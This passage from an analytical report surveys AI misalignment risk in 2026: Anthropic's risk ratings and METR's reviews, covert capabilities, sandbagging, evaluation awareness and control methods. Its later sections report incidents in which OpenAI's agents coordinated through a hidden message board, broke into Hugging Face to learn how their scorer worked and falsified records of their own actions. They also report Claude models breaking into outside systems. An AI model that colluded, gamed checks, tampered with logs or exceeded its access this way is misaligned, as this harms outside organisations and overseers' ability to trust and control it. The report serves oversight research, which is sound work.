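Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out than pervasive misalignment. The narrow condition that triggers it might be accidental, such as an odd phrase in a prompt, but it might also be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving. In the last two cases, it is another name for the treacherous turn, and the failures would happen where they do the most damage. thezvi thinks context-dependent misalignment could be more dangerous than the pervasive kind, and finds the argument against it weak because it rests mostly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models.

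### If models are better at hiding than Anthropic thinks

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Covert capabilities are those that would let a model intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain it, including by evading or influencing its monitors.

Most of the table depends on this claim, although the table does not include it. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because nobody has seen it in testing or in use. That is good evidence unless a misaligned model could have hidden its misalignment, in which case it is much weaker. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to catch most harmful projects, but they would catch fewer if the model were good at hiding. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, and it puts that possibility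 first in its list of limitations.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the models' ability to hide could matter. Suppose that, if the models are bad at hiding, there is a 1% chance that they have unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would fail to prevent 50% of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%. If the models are good at hiding, a clean record is less reassuring, so suppose the chance is 10% and safeguards would fail to prevent 95% of the harm. The product is then 9.5%, which is 19 times as large.

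If Anthropic is 90% sure that its models are bad at hiding, the average is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9.5% = 1.4%.

About two-thirds of that total comes from the case Anthropic considers unlikely. Using only the more probable case would give 0.5% and underestimate the risk almost threefold, because both factors get worse together, for the same reason. With other numbers, the gap could be smaller or much larger. But as long as strong covert capabilities would greatly increase the risk, the remaining doubt about them may account for most of it.

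The evidence for the claim comes from tests in which the models do poorly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests and perform badly on purpose. Anthropic has looked inside the models and found some evidence against this. In February it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to underperform on mathematics and software tests, because training had rewarded the model for doing well on similar tasks. Anthropic admitted that it was harder to rule out deliberate underperformance on tests of sabotage.

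These abilities also seemed to be growing. In the same February assessment, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to. Anthropic found the result concerning but not bad enough to undermine its conclusions. It later told METR that the experiments had problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

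The August edition includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which looks odd given that Claude's reliability is in question. Claude's criticisms may be useful, and according to thezvi it did raise a concern about whether the alignment tests measure what they should. But its approval is worth very little if the first claim is false.

### Five ratings in just over a year

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not fully negligible". They were moderately confident that it had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not think these general points were enough alone, so they examined each pathway separately.

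In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in nearly the same words, as "very low but not negligible". It gave four reasons. Its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, its tests had found no such goals, the model very probably could not hide them from those tests, and the model was too limited at hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do much harm while people and monitors were watching. To support the first reason, Anthropic described how much effort its researchers had needed to produce subtly misaligned models on purpose.

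In April, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

Anthropic's August rating was "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating out of caution because its models had recently broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In November it gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a "low" rating too (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This model was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

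We can't tell from labels like "very low" and "low" how much the risk rose between February and August. It might have doubled or gone up a hundredfold, and one reader might take "very low" to mean one in a thousand while another takes it to mean one in a million. thezvi complains that Anthropic has no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and would lean towards "medium". Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether thezvi and Anthropic disagree about the danger or only about the word.

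Verbal ratings also make risks hard to add up. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk includes this one, so it should be at least "low" too. Yet Anthropic suggests its arguments might still support "very low" overall. thezvi noticed the inconsistency, which would have been obvious if the ratings had been numbers.

In a footnote to the February edition, Anthropic says it is thinking of actions that would raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by half or more. This puts a number on the size of the harm, but Anthropic gives no figure for how likely such actions are. A wide range, such as "between one in a thousand and one in fifty", would tell readers more than "low" does and still admit the uncertainty, even if a single figure might look more precise than the evidence allows.

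Anthropic's description of what would raise the likelihood is more informative than its rating. Anthropic would call this kind of harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people always reviewed the models' work. It would call the harm highly plausible, depending on the models' goals and monitoring, if companies routinely gave models major technical work with very little human oversight, as they do with senior employees. Anthropic's use of Model 2 is partway between the first situation and the second.

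A large international group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 for governments. The report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It also finds that they are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It describes expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as divided and does not give the risk a single rating. The report came out in February, before the incidents that led Anthropic to change its rating.

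### What METR accepted and disputed

Anthropic sells the models it rates. It would lose money if it concluded that they were too dangerous to use, and its staff may sincerely believe in a safety argument partly because they built it. Self-assessment is not always self-serving, since Anthropic raised its rating in August when it could have defended the old one, but it did so after incidents that were already public.

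The usual remedy is outside review, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the first one. Of its reviews that deal with misalignment, the most detailed is *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dates from March and covers a document almost identical to the February section on sabotage. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with three of the four supporting claims, though it had significant doubts about the reasoning behind one of them, on the model's limited abilities. It was "uncertain" about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Most of the August argument depends on a similar claim.

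METR had two main objections. The first concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as artificial. METR wanted Anthropic to find out how often this happened and how much it changed the model's behaviour. The second objection was that the alignment tests had missed misbehaviour that METR knew about. While measuring the models' capabilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. None of this was severe, but it suggested that the tests might have missed other misbehaviour.

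METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The five may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up could have pressured them. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that recent models could sometimes evade monitoring under certain conditions.

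METR accepted the rating despite its many doubts about the argument, partly because people had by then used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident, so its agreement was only partly an endorsement of Anthropic's reasoning.

Anthropic has since published more about evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, Anthropic's tools for looking inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. But according to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. METR had asked for an investigation of those effects eight months earlier.

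METR has been more critical of Anthropic on a related danger, that AI will speed up research too much for people to manage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February edition of the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These reviews show that METR is willing to disagree publicly with a company it depends on for access.

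### How much the reviewers could see and publish

METR's access has varied a good deal. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts. For the March review it again saw the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also revised its document in response to METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. A published review therefore tends to understate how much the reviewers changed.

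For the March review, METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive material or veto publication. In the end METR reworded one minor point, and it says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

Three METR researchers had much less information for their October 2026 paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August edition and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

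A few weeks later, METR had far better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could share less of what it saw. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it described what was missing where it could. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on that evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's because METR does not sell the models.

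Anthropic could bring in more reviewers through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing the company and can request an outside review of a risk report. thezvi notes that the Trust did not request one in August and thinks it should next time.

### One assessment of four companies

METR has also made its own assessment, rather than checking a company's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public version.

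METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to capability, disposition and opportunity.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They did not have the means to make these deployments robust enough to survive serious efforts to find and shut them down.

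METR's conclusion is consistent with the "very low" rating it endorsed in March, though it may sound more alarming. Anthropic was rating the chance that a model's misbehaviour would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. A small group of unauthorised agents that somebody soon finds and switches off would be a serious failure of oversight, but nowhere near a catastrophe. METR's conclusion tells us more about monitors, because it concerns whether agents could escape notice at all. It also identifies the agents' inability to make a rogue deployment last as the reason the danger was small. That is a limit on capability, and it is likely to weaken as models improve.

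METR explains how independent the exercise was. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left unannounced before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then dropped out after seeing something it disliked. Companies could also have their non-public information removed or anonymized, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

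METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected its judgment. It objected to removals only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

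These weaknesses mostly bias the process toward understating the risk, because a company can remove embarrassing facts or leave, while nobody involved has a similar reason to exaggerate. METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore quite credible, since METR reached it despite that bias. Its more reassuring finding, that highly robust ones were out of reach, deserves somewhat more caution. METR also expected that finding to become outdated quickly. It predicted that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

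## The case that this is an ordinary problem of engineering and security

Anthropic's argument rests largely on whether its models have dangerous goals and how well they could hide them. People who see AI monitoring as an ordinary problem would have developers treat agents much as a bank treats its staff. A bank assumes that a few tellers are dishonest instead of trying to prove that every one is honest. It limits what each of them can reach, has someone else check the books, and keeps enough in reserve to survive the thefts it misses. People who take this view accept that monitors will sometimes fail, including when an agent's behaviour has adjusted to them, but banks stay in business even though fraudsters adjust to their safeguards too.

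The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades and shaped by people and institutions. They have since changed their minds about some of the points that matter most for monitors.

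### Capability and power

MIRI's argument goes almost directly from a system's capability to its victory over the people watching it. Narayanan and Kapoor put a step in between. What matters for risk, they think, is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, because they have better tools and more knowledge. So loss of control takes two steps:

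1. As an AI system becomes more capable, it gains more and more power.
2. The system uses that power against human interests, and people can no longer stop it.

People can try to stop a capable AI system from gaining power, or to stop it from using that power to cause harm. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about the first, so they rely on alignment for the second. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to work on the first. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but a capable agent still can't send money if nobody has given it access to an account. They would concentrate on limiting a system's opportunity to cause harm, rather than its capability or disposition to do so.

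*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that intelligence has always gone together with power. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire clever people, such as physicists. A more direct problem for monitors is that the limits on an agent's power are themselves software, and a capable agent may find a way through them. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw, gaining access that nobody had given them.

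Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that chess is a good guide to the future of AI. Computers win at chess largely because they are fast, and few real tasks depend so much on speed. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

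The prediction about persuasion is relevant to whether an agent could influence a human monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in some persuasion experiments the subjects had nothing to lose, and in others only a £20 bonus, which went to charity. We can learn little from such results about whether an AI could talk an employee into ignoring an alarm and risking their job. Even if the prediction is right, it covers only human monitors. AI models now do most of the reading, and persuading one of them may be much easier or much harder than persuading a person.

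*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives two counterexamples to the idea that machines far outperform people only where speed matters. Earlier methods of predicting protein structures had levelled off at around 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems are now proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for years. These are good reasons not to assume that people are already close to the limit of how well a clever agent can be caught.

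### Controls that do not depend on trust

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about control has concentrated too much on two extremes: alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI itself, and requiring a person to approve every action. The second usually ends badly, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. Many methods that engineers already use for other systems fall between these extremes. The examples in the right-hand column of this table show how they might apply to an agent that writes software.

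| Method | How it works | Possible use with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each worker gets only the access a task needs | The agent can edit one project but can't read passwords |
| Fail-safe | A fault puts the system into a safe state | If the monitor crashes, the agent's actions wait |
| Circuit breaker | Activity stops at a preset limit | The agent pauses after deleting 100 files |
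| Auditing | Someone checks the system before use or at intervals | A reviewer examines a sample of last month's changes |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that code meets its specification | The agent can't merge a change without such a proof |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system did | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days |

Several of these safeguards work even if nobody recognises the harmful action. A backup restores the files whether the agent deleted them by mistake, to get a better score or for a reason no one discovers. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in prices partly blamed on automated trading. The breakers stop trading when prices move too far, without having to judge what any trading program is doing.

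Each method has gaps. Nobody can recall an email full of stolen data, and a proof covers only what someone wrote into its specification. Overlapping methods can cover some of these gaps if they don't share the same weakness.

Safety engineers also have methods for finding the gaps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method used in safety-critical industries. It models a company's people and machines together as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. For each instruction, an analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. A monitor's order to block an action can fail in all of these ways, most of which require no cunning from the agent.

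Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a system's internals, advances in AI also improve the detection of deception, and many safeguards lie outside the AI. Organisations also test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

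That last argument holds for a crude or literal-minded system. It is weaker for one that behaves well in minor jobs because they are minor, as Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with their story about Bob, the mock dictator. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment of this kind as "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid whose path astronomers are still measuring. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares it instead to nuclear war, where more measurement would not settle the matter.

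### What changed in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to find out how a test was being scored. A year after the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor no longer described control that way.

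Security practitioners mostly blamed OpenAI for skipping basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw an alignment failure that they expected to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) try to find a position between these two views.

They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They also think safety researchers are wrong to treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, on the assumption that an endless list of dangers would follow. They would build defences against particular dangers, beginning with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out on their own. Biological and military risks also need specific defences. thezvi's objection to Anthropic's eight pathways, that nobody can list every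 danger, applies here too.

They are closer to the safety researchers on what to do next. Thirty-year-old security methods are not enough to protect against AI agents, and today's methods will fall behind unless companies and governments invest in better ones. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with that investment. They would still put additional money into control before alignment.

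Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They also want researchers to develop better ways of controlling capable agents, and someone to turn existing research into tools that companies can use. Finally, they want companies to reorganise so that they use these tools, and they call for standards for how companies govern themselves. This last recommendation may matter most, because if known methods would have stopped the break-in, the immediate problem was that nobody had put them in place.

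That is a problem for the original argument, because in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to be the main reason companies would keep AI under control. They thought poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and underestimated how uneven AI progress would be, with cybersecurity abilities improving faster than they had expected.

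They also think their "continuity hypothesis" has held up well. This is the view that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually, giving society time to respond. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This supports the "many shots" reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, though the support would be stronger if we could count the agents that hid their behaviour well.

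### Ordinary rules or emergency powers

If monitor failure is an ordinary problem, governments should be able to handle it by ordinary means. Kapoor and Narayanan defended a similar view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, before the incidents. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies can release.

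They suggest three signs that an intervention is extraordinary. It restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. An intervention with one of these features can still be justified, but each additional feature requires a stronger case.

Most of the essay concerns attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they worked as well as they did partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the leading models within months. They expect controls to become steadily more intrusive as people get around them. They would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand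 harm and recover from it, for example by paying people to report software flaws and helping hospitals and power companies test their defences. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient, ordinary policymaking this requires.

The May essay's three signs are a useful test for rules about monitoring, which the essay hardly discusses. A law requiring AI companies to monitor their own internal agents and report break-ins would put the burden on the companies whose agents might do the damage. Legislators would pass it in the normal way, and the harm has not been hypothetical since July 2026. So someone who fully agrees with the essay could support quite strict oversight inside AI companies. A worldwide halt to AI development would be much harder to justify on these terms, since it would restrict everyone before the worst harms had happened.

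### Do "rogue" and "evade" assume a mind?

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, argue that "rogue AI" is a contradiction. They say a truly general intelligence would step back and ask whether its plan still made sense, whereas people who fear rogue AI imagine one that follows an instruction so single-mindedly that it causes a disaster. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has set in motion and can't question it. Archer and Suhendra still think such models pose risks.

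The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related complaint about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's popular account of the OpenAI incident, which described secret AI "civilizations" whose agents became giddy with excitement and died trying. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprinted the core of Seth's argument, which is that agents experience nothing and want nothing. Seth says that language suggesting otherwise distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. The computer scientist Cal Newport also objects to such language in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, warns policymakers against reading intentions into what models do.

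Seth's worry about distraction is a good one. Saying "the agents escaped" makes a company sound like the victim of its own software, while saying "the company left a way out" draws attention to something the company can fix.

The concern about monitors doesn't depend on AI systems having minds. A system can come to evade its monitor if training, or some other kind of selection, favours whatever the monitor misses. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs, which nobody thinks had intentions, got past his filter this way.

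Seth compares an agent following its code to water running down a slope. A dam engineer knows that water has no wish to reach the valley, but still has to worry about every crack. The comparison understates the difficulty in one way, because no programmer wrote the instructions that led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Their behaviour came from training, and developers can't simply work it out by reading the code.

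The plot-extender theory doesn't remove the problem either. Human writing is full of people who get around rules, and a model connected to software tools can continue such a story by running real commands. If the model can't notice that the story has become absurd, that is a reason for concern.

The critics have a stronger case against claims about long-term plotting. A treacherous turn requires a tendency that persists across many tasks and stays hidden until a large opportunity arises. If an agent is only continuing the story in its context, a different story should produce different behaviour, and there is less reason to expect agents in separate conversations to pursue the same plan for months. Describing an agent as "desperate" in an incident report doesn't show whether it has such a tendency, but researchers can test for one by changing the context and seeing whether the misbehaviour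 persists.

### How far the comparison with employees goes

In ordinary security, a misaligned agent most resembles an insider threat, an employee or contractor who misuses access that the organisation gave them. Insiders know the procedures and are allowed in the building, so guarding the entrance does little to stop them. Companies instead limit each person's access, require two people for sensitive actions and keep records that insiders can't alter. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar access restrictions for AI.

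In some ways, a developer overseeing an AI agent is much better off than an employer overseeing a person. The developer can read the agent's reasoning, pause the agent at will, and run a copy through the same situation a thousand times with small changes, which no bank can do with a teller.

However, security teams usually plan for a small number of dishonest employees who act separately. Suppose 1% of a bank's staff would steal, and the bank requires two people to approve each large payment. If the two are chosen independently, the chance that both are thieves is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose two copies of one AI model approve the payments instead, and there is a 1% chance that the model is disposed to misbehave in this situation. If the copies always behave alike, the chance that both misbehave is 1 in 100, so the second approval adds no protection.

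Real copies work on different tasks and see different text, so the true figure would usually lie between these two. But Will Anderson, who works on multi-agent safety, warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment may be dangerously correlated across copies of a model. An employer who hires a thousand people will almost certainly hire some thieves but never a thousand, whereas a developer that runs a thousand copies of one model might find that either none or nearly all of them are misaligned. Anderson also finds that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe alone.

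Agents can also act faster than security teams are used to. The attack on Hugging Face took about two days and involved tens of thousands of automated actions, and IAPS reports that OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until about nine days after it began. Yet Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The incident therefore offers some support to both sides, because the monitoring closest to the agents was too slow but the target's defences worked.

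The prospect of prison, or of never working in the industry again, also deters human insiders. A developer can retrain or delete an agent, but whether that prospect changes the agent's behaviour depends on how the agent was trained. It may lead the agent to hide misbehaviour rather than avoid it. Deterrence is therefore much less reliable against an agent than against a human insider.

The insider comparison is still useful. It suggests that developers should plan for insiders who are numerous, very fast and possibly all alike, which would require much tighter limits than most companies place on their staff. The methods would still be ordinary, but applying them would take more effort than usual.

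### Fast adoption inside AI companies

The 2025 essay bases much of its reassurance on the slow spread of technology. Hospitals and regulators take years to trust a new tool, often with good reason. One company's software for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Cautious adoption of AI gives engineers time to find and repair weak monitors.

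AI companies can give a new model to their own engineers before anyone outside has seen it, without waiting for slower adopters such as hospitals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code. The reply argues that adoption is slow elsewhere because of institutions, not because of AI.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that government officials have concentrated on testing models before release and overlooked companies' internal use of them, which may begin well before that. No existing policy for managing the risks of the most advanced models would have required OpenAI to tell the public, or even the government, about the July break-in.

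Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that they neglected this stage. They can still reply that a company can restrict its internal agents as soon as it starts using them. But safety then depends on a few competing companies choosing to do so, rather than on the general slowness of society. The danger also won't stay inside those companies for long. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that any organisation giving agents passwords, tools and network access is like one running "its own small chemical plant".

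### What would count against this view

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. They also think their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Their own arguments suggest several other warning signs:

- AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
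- An agent evades its monitors competently for a long time, and people find out only by accident or after serious harm. This would contradict the continuity hypothesis.
- A company applies the known methods of control properly, and its agents get past them anyway.
- Companies know which precautions would work, face legal liability for failures, and still don't take them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels that could help track some of this. The first three are no signs of loss of control, signs only in research, and either isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. A gradual climb through the levels would fit the view that this is an ordinary problem, but a jump from laboratory signs to a disaster would not.

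The third warning sign is the most direct test, but people may disagree about whether it has happened. After almost any break-in, an expert can point to a precaution that would have prevented it. If every failure counts as a lapse in basic security, no failure could show that basic security is not enough. To avoid this, companies and their critics would have to write down in advance which precautions count as adequate, let outsiders confirm they are in place, and see whether capable agents can get past them.

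## What recent incidents and tests show

Some ordinary precaution was missing in each of the 2026 incidents, so they were not a test of that kind. They do provide evidence in a more basic dispute about whether present systems change their behaviour in response to supervision and whether oversight is keeping pace with them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data proving it had got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. The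 three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

Most of OpenAI's agents never found the message board (thezvi, 2026, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). Those that did had usually been given a problem they could not solve honestly. ExploitGym's makers accidentally built a test in which, they estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

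Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers from Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows they were worried that an automated scorer would check the record of their work, find that they had not used the intended flaw, and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they had on the first day.

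Hundreds of agents adjusted their behaviour to a monitor that did not exist. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious trials. In the cases they saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples, an agent proposed a malicious change to some code and described it misleadingly.

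The agents showed no such interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators suspect this is because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, so the agents may never have learned that it could affect their score. If they are right, the reasoning remained the most useful evidence because OpenAI deliberately tried not to train on it.

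The same reasoning shows that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in anyway, mostly because they thought the results would help everyone's attempts to cheat and that they should help their peers. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may partly explain why they joined.

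The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. According to Forlini, Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On the 19th, one of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools flagged unusual activity, and on the 20th OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. It later admitted that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

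Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then, a large share of the runs had ended for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack had mostly died down. This makes it harder to say how much damage Hugging Face's defences prevented.

The investigation had limits that affect its more reassuring findings. It covered dates chosen by OpenAI, and its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it described a plainly malicious act without saying so clearly. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would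 have caught any. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people therefore depends partly on analysis that tended to favor those agents.

According to thezvi, Greenblatt's main conclusion is that nobody has good methods for understanding or overseeing large groups of agents. Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, gave a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

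### Anthropic's late discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each one, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

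All three incidents happened in exercises like OpenAI's, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden flag from a fictional target. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding.

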